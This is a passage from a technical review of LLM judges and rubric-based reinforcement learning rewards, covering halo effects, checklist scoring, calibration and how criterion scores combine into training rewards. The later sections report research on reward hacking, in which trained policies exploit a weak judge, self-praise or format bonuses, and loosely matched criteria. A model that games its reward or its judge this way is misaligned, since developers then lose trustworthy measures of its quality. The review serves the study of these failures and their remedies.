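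The reversal tests described earlier were meant to rule out difficulty as the explanation, but a response can violate both a criterion and its supposed opposite. A stronger test would compare the judge's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts on the same responses and check whether the wording predicts the judge's errors. Until then, the classifier results show only that verdicts can be predicted from the criteria, which does not establish that the criteria bias the judge.

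### Letting the judge write its own criteria

If human definitions suit language models badly, a judge might do better with criteria it has written itself. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) tested this with a framework called GER-Eval, in which a model reads a task description, writes criteria with definitions and scales, and then uses them to score texts. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, usually wrote five to eight criteria per dataset.

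The criteria that models wrote were not always distinct. When Llama was given no examples, two-thirds of the six criteria it wrote for biomedical summaries were repeats. When criteria overlap, the total score counts the same quality more than once.

Siro and colleagues also correlated the scores each model gave with scored examples in the prompt with those it gave without them. Across the five models and four datasets, the average correlation was .71 for the models' own criteria and .76 for the human criteria, so judges weren't more consistent on average when they wrote their own criteria. Consistency isn't evidence against halo, because a judge that bases every score on one stable impression is perfectly consistent.

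### Splitting a criterion into yes/no questions

A broad term such as "coherence" leaves the judge room to score its general impression, and narrower questions should leave less. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a toolkit that implements several checklist methods, gives another reason to use checklists: yes/no answers avoid some of the subjectivity of graded scales.

CheckEval (Lee et al., 2025) converts each criterion into a list of questions, has the judge choose from a fixed set of answers to each, and combines the answers into a score. *Check-Eval*, a separate method from Pereira, Assumpçao and Lotufo (2024), also has a model generate a checklist and then apply it. They report that its scores correlate more strongly with human judgments than G-Eval's do.

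Take this summary: "It will close in June. The town council has voted seven to four to shut the Mill Street library. Campaigners had collected 3,000 signatures against the plan." A developer could divide coherence into four checks:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does every "it", "they" or "this" refer to something already named? | No |
| Can the reader follow the order of events? | Yes |
| Do all the sentences belong to the same story? | Yes |
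| Do any linking words, such as "but" or "because", fit? | Yes |

Three of the four answers are yes, so the score on a scale from 1 to 5 is 1 + 4 × 3/4 = 4. None of these answers should change if the summary gave the vote as nine to two.

Now suppose the second question is "Does the summary give a logical and correct account of events?" The vote count is wrong, so the correct answer is no, and coherence falls to 3. The judge has answered every question properly, but the coherence score now depends partly on accuracy. Overlapping questions can also count the same fault twice. If the developer adds "Is it clear what each sentence is about?" to the original four, the summary fails two of the five questions because of its opening "It". It then scores 3.4 instead of the 4.2 it would get for one failure.

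Even a well-divided checklist doesn't necessarily remove halo. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces random error, but it doesn't reduce the effect of an overall impression that influences every answer. Suppose accuracy and coherence each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.3, while the impression adds a variance of 0.25 and random error adds 1 to each answer. With one question per criterion, the two scores correlate at 0.55/2.25, or 0.24. With the average of four questions per criterion, they correlate at 0.55/1.5, or 0.37. The checklist scores are more reliable, but the impression also accounts for a larger share of their variance.

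*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared CheckEval with a prompt that asked directly for one overall score. The study used four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1) on four datasets and measured agreement with human scores by quadratic-weighted kappa. CheckEval did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and worse in seven, including all four on a set of essays by learners of English. On those essays, with GPT-4o-mini, kappa was .105 for CheckEval and .240 for direct scoring. Calibrating both methods on 200 human-scored essays raised kappa to .328 for CheckEval and .345 for direct scoring, so most of the gap came from how CheckEval's answers translated into points. These results are for overall scores, so they don't show whether CheckEval's checklist kept the criteria apart.

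### Requiring the judge to quote the text

If a judge has to point to evidence for each score, it should be harder to score from a general impression. Hong and colleagues built this requirement into a system called RULERS, which works in three stages:

1. A language model converts the rubric into a fixed list of traits and 20 checklist items, with rules for the evidence each item needs. The software stores this version and reuses it for every text, so that the judge can't reinterpret the rubric each time.
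2. The judge receives the text as numbered sentences and paragraphs. It gives each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and supplies quotations for each trait. The software checks that a quoted passage really appears in the sentence the judge cites.
3. A regression learns from 200 human-scored texts how to turn the trait scores into an overall score. A further step matches the distribution of human scores. For instance, if the lowest tenth of the human scores are 1s, the lowest tenth of the predictions become 1s.

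The software calculates each trait score from the checklist. If a trait has five items with answers 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, it has 6 of 10 possible points. On a scale from 1 to 6, that gives 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4.

To see what each stage contributed, the researchers removed them one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The values are quadratic-weighted kappa with the overall human scores:

| Version | Student essays | News and forum summaries | Learners' essays | Descriptions of data |
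|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | .708 | .398 | .529 | .614 |
| Without the fixed rubric | .677 | .341 | .506 | .548 |
| Without quoted evidence | .683 | .374 | .509 | .561 |
| Without matching the distribution | .657 | .340 | .491 | .504 |

Removing the quoted evidence lowered agreement in all four comparisons, by .02 to .05. The largest drop is only about 1.2 times its standard error if we treat the two versions' errors as independent. A text-by-text comparison might be more precise, but for now this is modest evidence that quotations improve agreement. The study didn't measure criterion confusion. Two of the datasets have human scores for separate traits, so the researchers could have checked whether the trait scores became more distinct.

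The quotation check also doesn't test whether the quoted text is relevant to the criterion. If a judge lowers the fluency score because of a factual error and quotes the false sentence as evidence, the quotation passes because the sentence is in the text, even though its grammar is fine. A person who reads the quotation could spot the confusion, which is an advantage over an unexplained score. When the fault is an omission, there may be nothing to quote.

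The scoring prompt also includes an "anti-halo constraint", which tells the judge not to give identical scores for all traits unless it can justify them. The study didn't test this instruction separately. A judge can comply by changing one score arbitrarily, and an essay that is equally good on every trait should get identical scores.

Calibration alone doesn't explain RULERS's whole advantage. When Hong and colleagues applied the same calibration to direct scoring, agreement rose by .04 to .11 but stayed .03 to .18 below RULERS. However, the calibration regression used only one overall score for direct scoring, while for RULERS it used several trait scores and other signals. Some of the remaining gap may come from that extra information rather than from the fixed rubric or the quotations. Giving the regression trait scores from a simpler judge would be a fairer control.

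### Learning how people would have scored

Calibration uses texts that people have already scored to fit a correction to the judge's scores. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 nine questions about each dialogue, each in a separate call. The questions covered qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, as well as the user's overall satisfaction. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to every permitted answer.

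A small neural network then predicted how a particular person would answer each question. Its first layer is

z = σ((W + Wₐ)·x)

where *x* contains all the answer probabilities and a constant, *W* contains weights shared by everyone, *Wₐ* adjusts them for annotator *a*, and σ is a nonlinear function. The annotator's weights allow for people who use the scale differently. The network trained on 741 sets of ratings from 24 annotators, who had scored 250 artificial dialogues. These are the correlations with human answers on 223 real dialogues:

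| Question | GPT-3.5's own answer | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | .143 | .350 |
| Presence of citations | .347 | .511 |
| Redundancy | .030 | .279 |
| Conciseness | .057 | .318 |
| Efficiency | .059 | .249 |

The direction of the improvement is more believable than its size. On the artificial dialogues, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) for satisfaction was 0.396, less than half the 0.82 that always guessing the average would give. Predictions that accurate should correlate with the scores at about .87 or more, but Hashemi and colleagues report a correlation of .401. The two figures are incompatible if both pool all the annotators.

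The network predicts each answer from the model's answers to all nine questions, so in principle it could learn to remove spillover. It could also add confusion, because it is trained to reproduce human ratings. If annotators who dislike a dialogue mark it down on everything, the network will learn to do the same. The study didn't examine how distinct the criteria were before or after calibration.

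### What 100 human-scored essays can fix

A simpler calibration shifts every score by the same number of points. This corrects a judge's general severity, which was large in Sunkavalli's audit. On the Portuguese exam essays, marked out of 1,000, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below the human reference on average and Llama 3.3 scored 30 above it. Averaged over the judges, the root-mean-square error on new essays fell from 191 points to 167 when the shift was estimated from ten human-scored essays, to 162 with 30 and to 160 with 100.

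The improvement levels off because

total error² = offset² + remaining error²

Removing Claude Sonnet 4.6's offset of 189 points would reduce its total error from 243 to √(243² − 189²), or about 153 points. Llama 3.3's error would fall only from 183 to about 180. The remaining error is disagreement about particular essays, some of which may come from mistakes in the human scores. Stretching or compressing the scale as well as shifting it reduced the average error to 154, but the difference from shifting alone was within the uncertainty.

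The correction still matters for pass/fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After an offset based on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. The offset also must be re-estimated when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than version 4.5.

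### Why an offset can't undo spillover

Suppose a judge scores fluency correctly except that it takes off one point whenever a text contains a factual error, and half the texts contain one. Its fluency scores are half a point too low on average. Adding 0.5 to all of them reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.71 to 0.5. But the accurate texts now score half a point too high and the inaccurate ones half a point too low, so a factual error still lowers the fluency score by a full point. The correlation between accuracy and fluency scores doesn't change.

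To remove the spillover, the correction to fluency has to depend on accuracy. Take the invented judge from the earlier matrix, which lowered accuracy by 2.0 and fluency by 0.6 for a factual error, and accuracy by 0.1 and fluency by 2.0 for grammatical errors. If each edit deserved a two-point drop on its own criterion and none on the other, then

accuracy drop = a + 0.05f

fluency drop = 0.3a + f

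where *a* and *f* are the drops that the text deserves. Solving for *f* gives

f = (fluency drop − 0.3 × accuracy drop) / 0.985

For the factual error, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.6)/0.985 = 0, so the fluency score returns to its original level. For a text with both faults, the judge would lower accuracy by 2.1 points and fluency by 2.6, and the formula would give the correct fluency drop of 2 points.

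Estimating this correction requires texts in which one quality changes and the others stay fixed, with people confirming how far each score should move. Five criteria have 20 possible spillovers between them, while a general severity adjustment has only five offsets, so this correction needs much more data. The spillover may also vary with the fault, as it did in GPT-3.5 for severe and mild contradictions. If so, one fixed coefficient would correct some texts too much and others too little.

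Ordinary human-scored texts are a poor substitute. If accuracy and fluency correlate at 0.9 across them, the variance of each estimated coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A regression on such texts also estimates how well accuracy predicts fluency, not just how much it spills over into the judge's fluency score. When the judge's fluency scores are noisy, a high accuracy score is evidence of good fluency, so the regression may add points for it where removing spillover would mean subtracting them. Halo effects in the annotators' scores would push the regression further toward adding points.

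An overall impression that comes from something else, such as length, is even harder to remove, because the judge gives two scores but there are now three unknowns: accuracy, fluency and the impression. The developer would have to measure the source of the impression and include it in the correction.

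## What do these errors do to criterion-level rewards in training?

A wrong criterion score misleads readers of an evaluation, but in training it also changes the model that wrote the text, which then produces more of whatever scored well. If good style raises a judge's accuracy scores, training will favour style, and the model's writing may become less accurate.

### From several scores to one reward

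In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) writes several replies to a prompt, and each reply gets a reward. The training algorithm then makes the better-rewarded replies more likely and the others less likely. It needs one number per reply, so the developer has to combine the criterion scores.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives a yes/no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and pitfalls (mistakes to avoid) 0.9. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10.

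Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, argue that weighted criteria are useful because they give partial credit. Developers differ in how they handle penalties. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, credit a reply for each undesirable property it avoids, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1. But the formula in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) can produce negative rewards.

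A third option is a gate. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), a reply that fails a critical criterion can lose its reward for all the other criteria. Suppose a reply scores 2 for accuracy and 5 for style, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weighted sum is 2.9, but a gate that requires an accuracy score of at least 3 reduces the reward to 0.

The rubric itself may count one fault twice. In an example from Gunjal and colleagues, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient. An essential criterion requires the correct formula, and an important one requires the calculation steps. A reply that gives the right dose without any calculation fails both and loses 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, or 32% of the reward.

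### Spillover changes the weights

Suppose a judge's scores depend on a reply's true accuracy and style as follows:

accuracy score = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × style

style score = 0.1 × accuracy + 0.9 × style

In matrix form, s = Lq, where *q* holds the true qualities, *s* the scores, and the rows of *L* are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.9). The developer sets weights *w* of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for style. The reward is

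w·s = w·(Lq) = (Lᵀw)·q

so the effective weights, which apply to the true qualities, are Lᵀw:

accuracy: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

style: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55

A reply that gains one point of style and loses one point of accuracy should lose 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points of reward. Instead it gains 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. The developer wanted accuracy to count more than twice as much as style, but training now rewards giving up accuracy for style.

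Reweighting with non-negative weights can't fully correct this, because style would have an effective weight of 0.4 even with all the weight on the accuracy score. To get effective weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for style, the developer would have to weight the accuracy score at 1.2 and the style score at −0.2. Calculating these weights also requires knowing *L*, which takes experiments on edited texts.

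Some spillover helps the developer. When the invented judge from earlier sees a factual error, it lowers fluency 30% as much as accuracy. When it sees a grammatical error, it lowers accuracy 5% as much as fluency. If each score has a weight of 0.5, the effective weights are 0.65 for accuracy and 0.525 for fluency. Training with this judge would discourage factual errors more than the developer intended, which the developer might welcome.

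Because spillover can vary with the fault, the effective weights can also change as training changes the replies.

As with checklist questions, adding criteria averages out random error but not halo. If the reward is the mean of ten criterion scores, independent random errors with a variance of 1 each add only 0.1 to the variance of the reward, while a shared impression that shifts all ten scores equally, also with a variance of 1, adds 1.

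Spillover can also make a reply wrongly pass or fail a gate. With the accuracy formula above and an accuracy gate at 3, a reply with a true accuracy of 2 and a style of 5 scores 3.2 for accuracy and passes. A reply with a true accuracy of 4 and a style of 1 scores 2.8 and fails. If the judge gives only one overall score, the developer doesn't know what weights it applied.

### How many separate signals do the criteria provide?

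If criteria are strongly correlated, adding more of them provides little new information. Suppose *K* scores have equal variance σ² and every pair correlates at *r*. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

The average of *n* independent scores would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of criteria:

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

| Correlation between criteria | 5 criteria count as | 20 criteria count as |
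|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 20.00 |
| 0.30 | 2.27 | 2.99 |
| 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.50 |
| 0.93 | 1.06 | 1.07 |

In Feuer and colleagues' 2025 study, most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93. At a correlation of 0.93, five criteria are equivalent to only 1.06 independent ones. However, averaging over many questions may have inflated those correlations. Training depends on how strongly the criteria's scores correlate across different replies to the same prompt, and that correlation could be much lower.

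A low effective number means that the weights make little difference, whether it comes from the judge or from the replies themselves. Suppose one developer weights five criteria equally, while another gives the first a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the two rewards correlate at 0.71. If the criteria correlate at 0.93, the rewards correlate at 0.99, so the second developer's emphasis on one criterion has almost no effect. The small remaining differences between the scores could still contain useful information, but noise can easily hide them.

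The same formula applies to errors. If the residual halo in Sunkavalli's test of joint and separate scoring was all judge error, five criteria reduced the error variance as much as 2.2 independent ones would when scored jointly, and as much as 3.0 would when scored separately.

### When anchoring cancels out

Many of these studies train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reply with the others for the same prompt. The advantage of a reply is

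advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO makes replies with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If four replies have rewards of 4, 4, 3 and 3, the mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. An anchor that lowers all four rewards by the same amount doesn't change the advantages.

It's different if the anchor affects only one reply. Here the first reward falls by 1.2:

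| Reply | Original reward | Advantage | New reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +1.00 | 2.8 | −0.85 |
| 2 | 4 | +1.00 | 4 | +1.71 |
| 3 | 3 | −1.00 | 3 | −0.43 |
| 4 | 3 | −1.00 | 3 | −0.43 |

The first reply was one of the two best but now has the lowest advantage, so training discourages it more than the two worse replies. A drop of 0.7, about the largest average effect in Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment with displayed scores, would lower its advantage to −0.06, and training would no longer encourage it.

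A scored example or reference answer that appears in the prompt for every reply is a shared anchor. If it moves every reward the same fraction of the way toward one number, the differences between replies shrink, but dividing by the standard deviation restores them unless rounding has erased them. For example, moving 60% of the way toward 1 turns scores of 4 and 3 into 2.2 and 1.8, and a judge that can return only whole numbers would give both replies a 2.

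A score from an earlier draft would be a different anchor for each reply, so it wouldn't cancel. Neither would the judge's own earlier scores in joint scoring. Suppose the judge moves its second criterion score a fraction *b* of the way toward the first. The reward is then

w₁s₁ + w₂((1 − b)s₂ + b·s₁) = (w₁ + b·w₂)s₁ + (1 − b)w₂s₂

Anchoring shifts weight to whichever criterion the judge scores first. With *b* = 0.5 and intended weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for style, scoring accuracy first gives effective weights of 0.85 and 0.15, while scoring style first gives 0.35 and 0.65. A developer could vary the order between prompts, for average weights of 0.60 and 0.40, but should keep it the same for all replies to one prompt so that the algorithm compares them using the same effective weights.

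A judge's harshness doesn't cancel as neatly on yes/no criteria, because it changes the verdict only for replies near the borderline. A criterion also contributes nothing, whatever its weight, when every reply in the group gets the same verdict, because a constant cancels. *RuACT* (2026) reports how often this happened when Qwen3-4B trained on medical prompts. The criterion was out of reach for the policy's ordinary replies in 25.19% of prompt-criterion pairs and saturated in 35.69%. If the judge then makes a mistake about just one reply, the criterion affects training only through that mistake.

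### Normalising each criterion separately

With GRPO, different combinations of criterion scores can produce the same advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two replies and two yes/no rewards. If one reply gets neither reward, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the other gets one reward or both. (The paper's standard deviation divides by *n* − 1, which makes the advantages smaller than in the table above.) The paper's method normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them up. The advantages are then ±0.71 if the better reply gets one reward and ±1.41 if it gets both.

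Normalising each reward separately can erase differences between replies. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three replies earn (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. They claim that their method gives non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights the two sets of normalised rewards cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero.

Normalising the scores doesn't remove spillover either. In the example with effective weights of 0.45 for accuracy and 0.55 for style, suppose the true qualities are independent and have equal variance. If the developer normalises the two scores before combining them, accuracy gets 47% of the total weight and style gets 53%. Training still favours style because each score was already a mixture of the two qualities.

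Normalising each criterion separately can amplify an isolated error. Suppose 15 of 16 replies pass a style criterion, and the judge fails the other one because it contains a factual error. With the standard deviation from the first table, that reply's style advantage is −3.87. In a weighted sum of ten criteria, the judge's mistake might be a small part of the total.

Liu and colleagues' experiments used rule-based rewards, so they don't measure judge error. On a tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with their method averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, compared with 30.2% when trained with GRPO. The share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with their method and 76.3% with GRPO.

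Their mathematics experiments, which rewarded correct answers and staying within 4,000 tokens, show that how easy a reward is to earn can matter more than its weight. When DeepSeek-R1-1.5B was trained, both methods reached the full score for length within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. For the 7-billion-parameter version, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the average share of overlong answers on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

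Spillover could be worse when some criteria are easier to improve than others. If style is easier to improve than accuracy, and better style also raises the accuracy score, the policy may learn to improve style even when style has the smaller effective weight.

Gating the length reward, so that the policy earned it only for correct answers, worked better in the same experiments. AIME accuracy with separate normalisation rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. This gate relied on a check against the known answer. If it relied on an LLM judge's accuracy score instead, a stylish wrong answer could still earn the length reward.

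### Weighted sums against one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues' comparison of a single overall score with a fixed weighted sum is the most direct test of aggregation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. The policy wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. The single score did best overall, and its relative gains over a judge that rated replies without a rubric reached 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues describe the fixed weighted sum as easier to control but sometimes brittle.

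The two methods also differed in how they combined criteria, how detailed the judge's answers were and how they handled pitfalls, so this doesn't mean that criterion confusion is harmless or that an overall score avoids it. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and on HealthBench. If the policy learned to exploit an error in that judge, the same error could have raised its test score. The GPQA result is more reassuring because it depends on choosing the right answer.

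The researchers also changed the rubric and tested the policies on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts:

| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| Essential criteria only | 34.9% |
| All criteria | 37.2% |
| No pitfalls | 37.2% |
| No importance labels | 38.8% |

Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important did no apparent harm. This may be because the criterion scores were strongly correlated, so changing the weights hardly changed the reward. The labels may also have been poor, or the difference may be due to chance. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the generated pitfalls were too vague to matter.

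They also trained a policy with the same four generic criteria for every prompt: correct information, a full answer, conciseness and practical helpfulness. It did worse than the policies trained with prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to requirements that the generic criteria left out, but broad criteria may also let the judge's overall impression influence the scores more. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

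Useful training doesn't seem to require an especially good judge. On synthetic medical rubrics, a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 26.7% with the overall-score method and 22.0% without a rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored 27.9% with the rubric and 25.3% without. The benefit was uneven, since the rubric added only 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

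### "Rubric anchors" are not score anchors

The "anchors" in Huang and colleagues' *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* are criteria that guide the policy toward a style or behaviour, and are unrelated to anchoring on scores. The researchers built more than 10,000 rubrics and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples. The model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Its Judgemark score rose by 13.0 points, and its average gain on the other six was 3.9. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell by 1.9.

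*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found a similar trade-off. The trained model improved on several open-ended tasks, especially Arena-Hard v2.0, but got worse on IFEval and a second instruction-following test. This could happen if style affected the scores for other criteria during training, or equally if the rubrics rewarded style and the policy learned exactly what they rewarded.

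One of the style rubrics seems to encourage halo. It has separate 1-to-5 scores for voice, ideas and language, but also a general rule that any hint of artificiality is a significant failure. A judge that lowers all three scores for one artificial phrase may be following the instructions. The scores would then look like halo even though the rubric had caused the overlap.

Huang and colleagues also found that the policy learned to exploit particular criteria early in training. They examined replies with unusually high rewards, wrote a new rubric to penalise the tricks they found, and used it in later stages. They report that this allowed longer and more stable training. They also saw a "seesaw effect": training on strict instructions and creative tasks together often reduced overall performance. They attribute this to conflicting goals and give no evidence that confusion between criterion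 scores was responsible.

### Policies that exploit a weak judge

Mahmoud and colleagues studied cases where a policy improves according to its training judge but not according to stronger judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the verdicts. Every judge scored all criteria in one call, so its earlier verdicts could have influenced later ones.

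Every 25 steps, the researchers identified criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. They then calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The false share can rise even if the policy doesn't exploit more errors. If the policy gained 61 real improvements and 39 false ones in an early period, then 21 real and 39 false ones later, the false share would rise from 39% to 65%. But the weak judge's rewards kept rising while the panel's levelled off, which is better evidence of exploitation. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept improving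 and reached 0.316.

Of 53,447 false credits, 36.0% involved accepting only part of a requirement, 34.6% treating something unstated as present, and 29.4% matching a criterion too loosely. These mistakes don't establish halo, because a judge with a good overall impression of a reply might make all of them, but so might one that reads each criterion carelessly. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, "Vacuous Credit", in which judges give high criterion scores although the required information or action is missing. Explicit checks for the missing content improved training on medical tasks, but they would help whether the cause was halo or careless reading.

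An experimenter could separate the explanations by improving only the style of one of these replies. If the judge credits the reply with a missing medical fact only after the edit, style has affected the factual criterion. If it gives that credit both before and after, this is not evidence of spillover.

Even the strong judge produced a policy that other evaluations disliked. On the medical prompts, the panel preferred the trained policy 85.8% of the time when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model 78.4% of the time without it. These are the changes in the rubric-free scores, on a scale from 1 to 7:

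| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

With the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, even a perfect judge, with no criterion confusion, would reward long replies that covered more points, as long as their faults weren't in the rubric. In those rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or disclaimer, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content.

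The rubric-free scores could also contain spillover. The drop in factual correctness is 29% of the drop in conciseness, so a judge that lowers correctness scores for wordy replies could produce the smaller drop even if the facts were no worse. Completeness scores rose, so a single overall impression can't have set every score. The trained policy's replies contained more incorrect claims, but they also contained more claims overall, so we can't tell from that count whether the error rate rose.

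Another weakness of checking one LLM judge with others is that judges often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found this pattern, including among developers' more expensive models. If Mahmoud and colleagues' panel shared a halo effect with the training judge, the panel would have accepted some of the credit that judge gave wrongly.

They also tested a signal that needs no judge. They generated replies with the rubric in the policy's prompt, then compared each reply's log-probability with and without the rubric. The gap should shrink as the policy learns to write such replies without the rubric. The signal tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. But it measures how well the policy has learned to follow the rubric, so it can't detect a quality that the rubric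 omits. Each configuration had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Adding a known bias to the reward

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a causal test. They added a known bias to the reward:

training reward = original judge's score + 0.5 × bias feature

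The feature is 1 if a second judge finds it in the reply and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases (the tone bias), self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained a separate Qwen3-4B model for each feature, both on the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct and on HealthBench. They tracked the original score separately so they could see when the policy began to optimize for the bonus instead.

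This happened in six of the eight runs. The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful replies during the first 60 steps, and a value below 1 means it was less common in successful ones. The last column shows the final score, which is on IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the HealthBench runs.

| Training data | Bias | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Final score |
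|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |

Training without a bias raised the model's scores on the two tests from 31.7 and 42.8 to 33.3 and 47.4. With self-praise, the policy scored lower on both tests than it had before training.

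An overall impression would affect the reward much as this bonus does. If self-praise raised every criterion score by the same amount, the weighted sum would rise by that amount too. The experiment therefore shows what a halo effect with a known source could do in training, but not that judges normally have one this large. If the original score runs from 0 to 1, the bonus is half the scale, or two points on every criterion of a five-point rubric.

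Group comparison may help explain why exploitation took so long to begin in some runs. If none of the replies to a prompt contains self-praise, the bonus is zero for all of them and doesn't affect training. If one reply in 1,000 contains it, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 replies will include such a reply. Wang and colleagues think rarity may also explain why two of the runs showed no exploitation.

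They suggest that policies find a bias sooner when the biased feature tends to accompany good replies, because training on real quality also makes the feature more common. The odds ratios fit this explanation, but there were only six runs, and the features also differed in how common they were and how easy they were to produce. If it is right, spillover between qualities that tend to occur together could start affecting training early.

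### Remedies tried in training

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at every training step, so the policy can't keep optimising for a fixed rubric. All replies to a prompt get the same reduced rubric, which keeps the comparison between them fair. Dropping criteria may stop the policy from relying on one easily exploited criterion. It shouldn't remove a halo effect, because the judge's overall impression also affects the scores for the remaining criteria.

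*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. Clearer requirements might have prevented some of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues reported, and adding penalties for errors might have reduced the incentive for long replies. But a judge that confuses two well-written criteria would still misapply the repaired rubric.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) restricts what the judge sees for each criterion and uses deterministic checks where possible. This could prevent some spillover, since a judge that sees only the final answer can't react to the style of the explanation. Restricting the view is harder when the criterion is fluency, because the judge has to read the sentences, including any factual errors in them.

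### Isolating the errors in a training run

None of these training studies isolates criterion confusion or anchoring between criterion scores. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of a bias, but they added that bias to the total. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the judge, which changed every kind of judging error at once. Gunjal and colleagues changed how scores were aggregated but didn't measure whether the score on one criterion depended on quality on another.

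Liu and colleagues' mathematics task could isolate the effect of spillover, because software can check both the answer and its length. An experimenter could train one policy with the true scores and another with 40% of the length score mixed into the correctness score. If both versions used the same prompts and weights, and each was trained several times, any consistent difference between them would come from the added spillover.

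An experiment on anchoring would need an LLM judge. One could train two policies with the same judge and rubric, listing accuracy first for one policy and style first for the other, then compare them using human ratings or factual tests. If anchoring shifts weight to the first criterion, the accuracy-first policy should become more accurate than the style-first one. Training a third policy with the same judge scoring each criterion in a separate call would help show whether the difference came from the judge's earlier scores or from how the order changed its reading of the rubric.
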